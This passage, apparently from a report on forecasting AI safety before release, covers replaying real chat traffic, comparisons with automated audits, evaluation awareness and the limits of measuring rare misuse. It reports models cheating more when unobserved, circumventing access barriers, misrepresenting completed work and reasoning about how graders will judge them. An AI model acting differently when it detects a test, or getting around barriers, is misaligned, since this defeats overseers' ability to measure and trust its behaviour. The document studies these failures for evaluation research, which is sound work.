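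The WildChat rates were off by a factor of roughly three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. For the three models in the paper by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat rates also predicted which of two models would have the higher rate in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These estimates are useful to an evaluator who has no other estimate of real rates, but they are too inaccurate to determine whether a rate is just above or just below a limit.

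Predictions from WildChat were much less accurate for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This seems inconsistent with the average factor of 3.6 that they report for all misaligned behaviour, unless they averaged the errors in different ways. A few extreme errors may explain much of the 37-fold difference. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, so models had few chances to fail at long tasks.

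Outside evaluators also usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

In a separate experiment, Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit, in which a language model holds invented conversations meant to draw out serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

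This is surprising because WildChat consists largely of everyday questions, while Petri tests for deception, help with misuse and resistance to oversight. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Everyday conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as excessive compliance and made-up facts. In that case, both methods measure general quality, and we can learn little about rare, serious failures from either ranking.

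Sheahan and Carroll found similar trends over time with both methods, and a shared trend can make rankings agree closely even if the methods measure different things. Comparing WildChat scores with Petri's results for serious failures alone would be a better test. Until someone does that, an evaluator shouldn't treat a good WildChat ranking as evidence that a model resists deliberate misuse.

### When a model recognises the test

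Even when a test contains the same requests as real use, a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently. The violation rate then applies only to test conditions.

Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model judged whether each conversation came from a test. Monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

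| Measure | Real conversations | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy labels the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | Within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate | 0.84–76.0% |

The separate copy seems to have relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. The figures show that replaying real chats removes most of the cues in the conventional tests. Those tests covered coding, mathematics, cheating and scheming, but not sets of harmful requests, so the figures don't measure how often models recognise misuse tests.

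Simulated agent tasks contain more cues that they are tests. On the 54,218 Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. The judge mistook GPT-6 Astra's simulated continuation for the real one 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was somewhat easier to recognise than the best earlier version. When OpenAI removed every task on which either model's reasoning showed awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Awareness that appears in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's better result, but unwritten awareness could still have affected it.

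OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, acknowledges that deployment simulation has the same problem as fixed tests, because inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal that an environment is artificial. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant pointed out that tool errors make models suspect an artificial environment in both real and simulated conversations.

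Evaluation awareness has become more common in the newest models. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's test runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

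Anthropic looks for signs that a model knows it is being tested in its internal activity as well as in its writing. In 43% of audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and acted differently as a result. The share was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little indication of whether this awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The true share may also be higher. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

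Two recent experiments found effects in opposite directions. In one, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because the experiment used a single environment and took a couple of days, but it suggests that a recognisable test could make Fable 5.2 look much safer than it is.

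Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six OpenAI models they studied looked less safe in a test than in comparable situations during real use of Codex. The test presents an agent with a barrier, such as an access error, and the agent succeeds if it doesn't try to get around it. Success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), which adds that the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

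The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker. A model that mistakes a warning for an attacker's instruction has a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that this was an evaluation had no significant effect, but naming the correct purpose raised success rates substantially and naming a wrong one lowered them.

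A developer can't correct a test result by adding a standard allowance for evaluation awareness, because even the direction of the error depends on the model and the test. The purpose of many misuse tests is easy to guess because the requests openly state a harmful aim. That might make models refuse more often in the test than in real use, but Hsu and Arnesen studied warnings, not harmful requests from users. OpenAI reports that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use, so a biased test can still be useful for comparing models.

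### What past traffic reveals about misuse

The forecasts for violent and non-violent wrongdoing were among the most accurate for GPT-5.4, which suggests that replaying conversations can predict common kinds of misuse. But chance probably contributed to this accuracy, because the forecast for violent wrongdoing had a margin of error of about a third in each direction. Its rate of 15.9 per 100,000 was based on about 30 flagged replies in 200,000 conversations. The forecast for extremism was based on about two flagged replies and was too low by a factor of 3.5.

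These rates also differ from the violation rates in most misuse tests, because they count flagged replies as a share of all replies. If h is the share of messages that ask for something harmful and v is the model's violation rate on those messages, then roughly

r = h × v

Suppose 0.5% of messages ask for help with violent crime and the model complies with 3.2% of them. The failure rate is 16 per 100,000 messages. If such requests become twice as common, the rate doubles to 32 although the model hasn't changed. A developer who wants to know how well the safeguards work must also count the harmful requests in the sample and estimate the compliance rate v separately.

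OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. A product with a billion conversations would still have about 100 such failures, and even one may be too many if the misuse could kill many people.

The sample may also underrepresent deliberate misuse. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, API use, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. They had privacy and technical reasons for some of these exclusions, but someone planning a crime has an obvious reason to use a temporary chat or refuse to share data.

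The prefixes also come from people using the old model. A user who learned that it refused direct requests may have given up or switched to a disguise that worked. The simulation generates only one reply, so it shows how the new model responds to that disguise but not how the user would reword the request after a refusal. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in overall forecasts when they simulated more turns, but persistent attackers hardly affect those forecasts.

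New misuse is even harder to predict this way. People rarely ask a model for help with a task they know it can't do, so a weaker model's traffic contains few of the requests that a stronger one will attract. The automated search in step 3 would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but it doesn't fill this gap because it looked only for new kinds of misalignment, not misuse. For GPT-5.4, a search of real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. Williams and colleagues take this as evidence against any that occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming that their search finds everything that appears at least ten times. That limit is nearly seven times the 3/n bound for 700,000 conversations.

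To measure rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting the result with weights. This would estimate misuse that is rare in past traffic more precisely but, like any importance weighting, can't cover requests absent from that traffic. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for failures that seldom appear in routine traffic. These agents can find failures that no past user has triggered but, like other adaptive tests, can't measure how often future users will trigger them.
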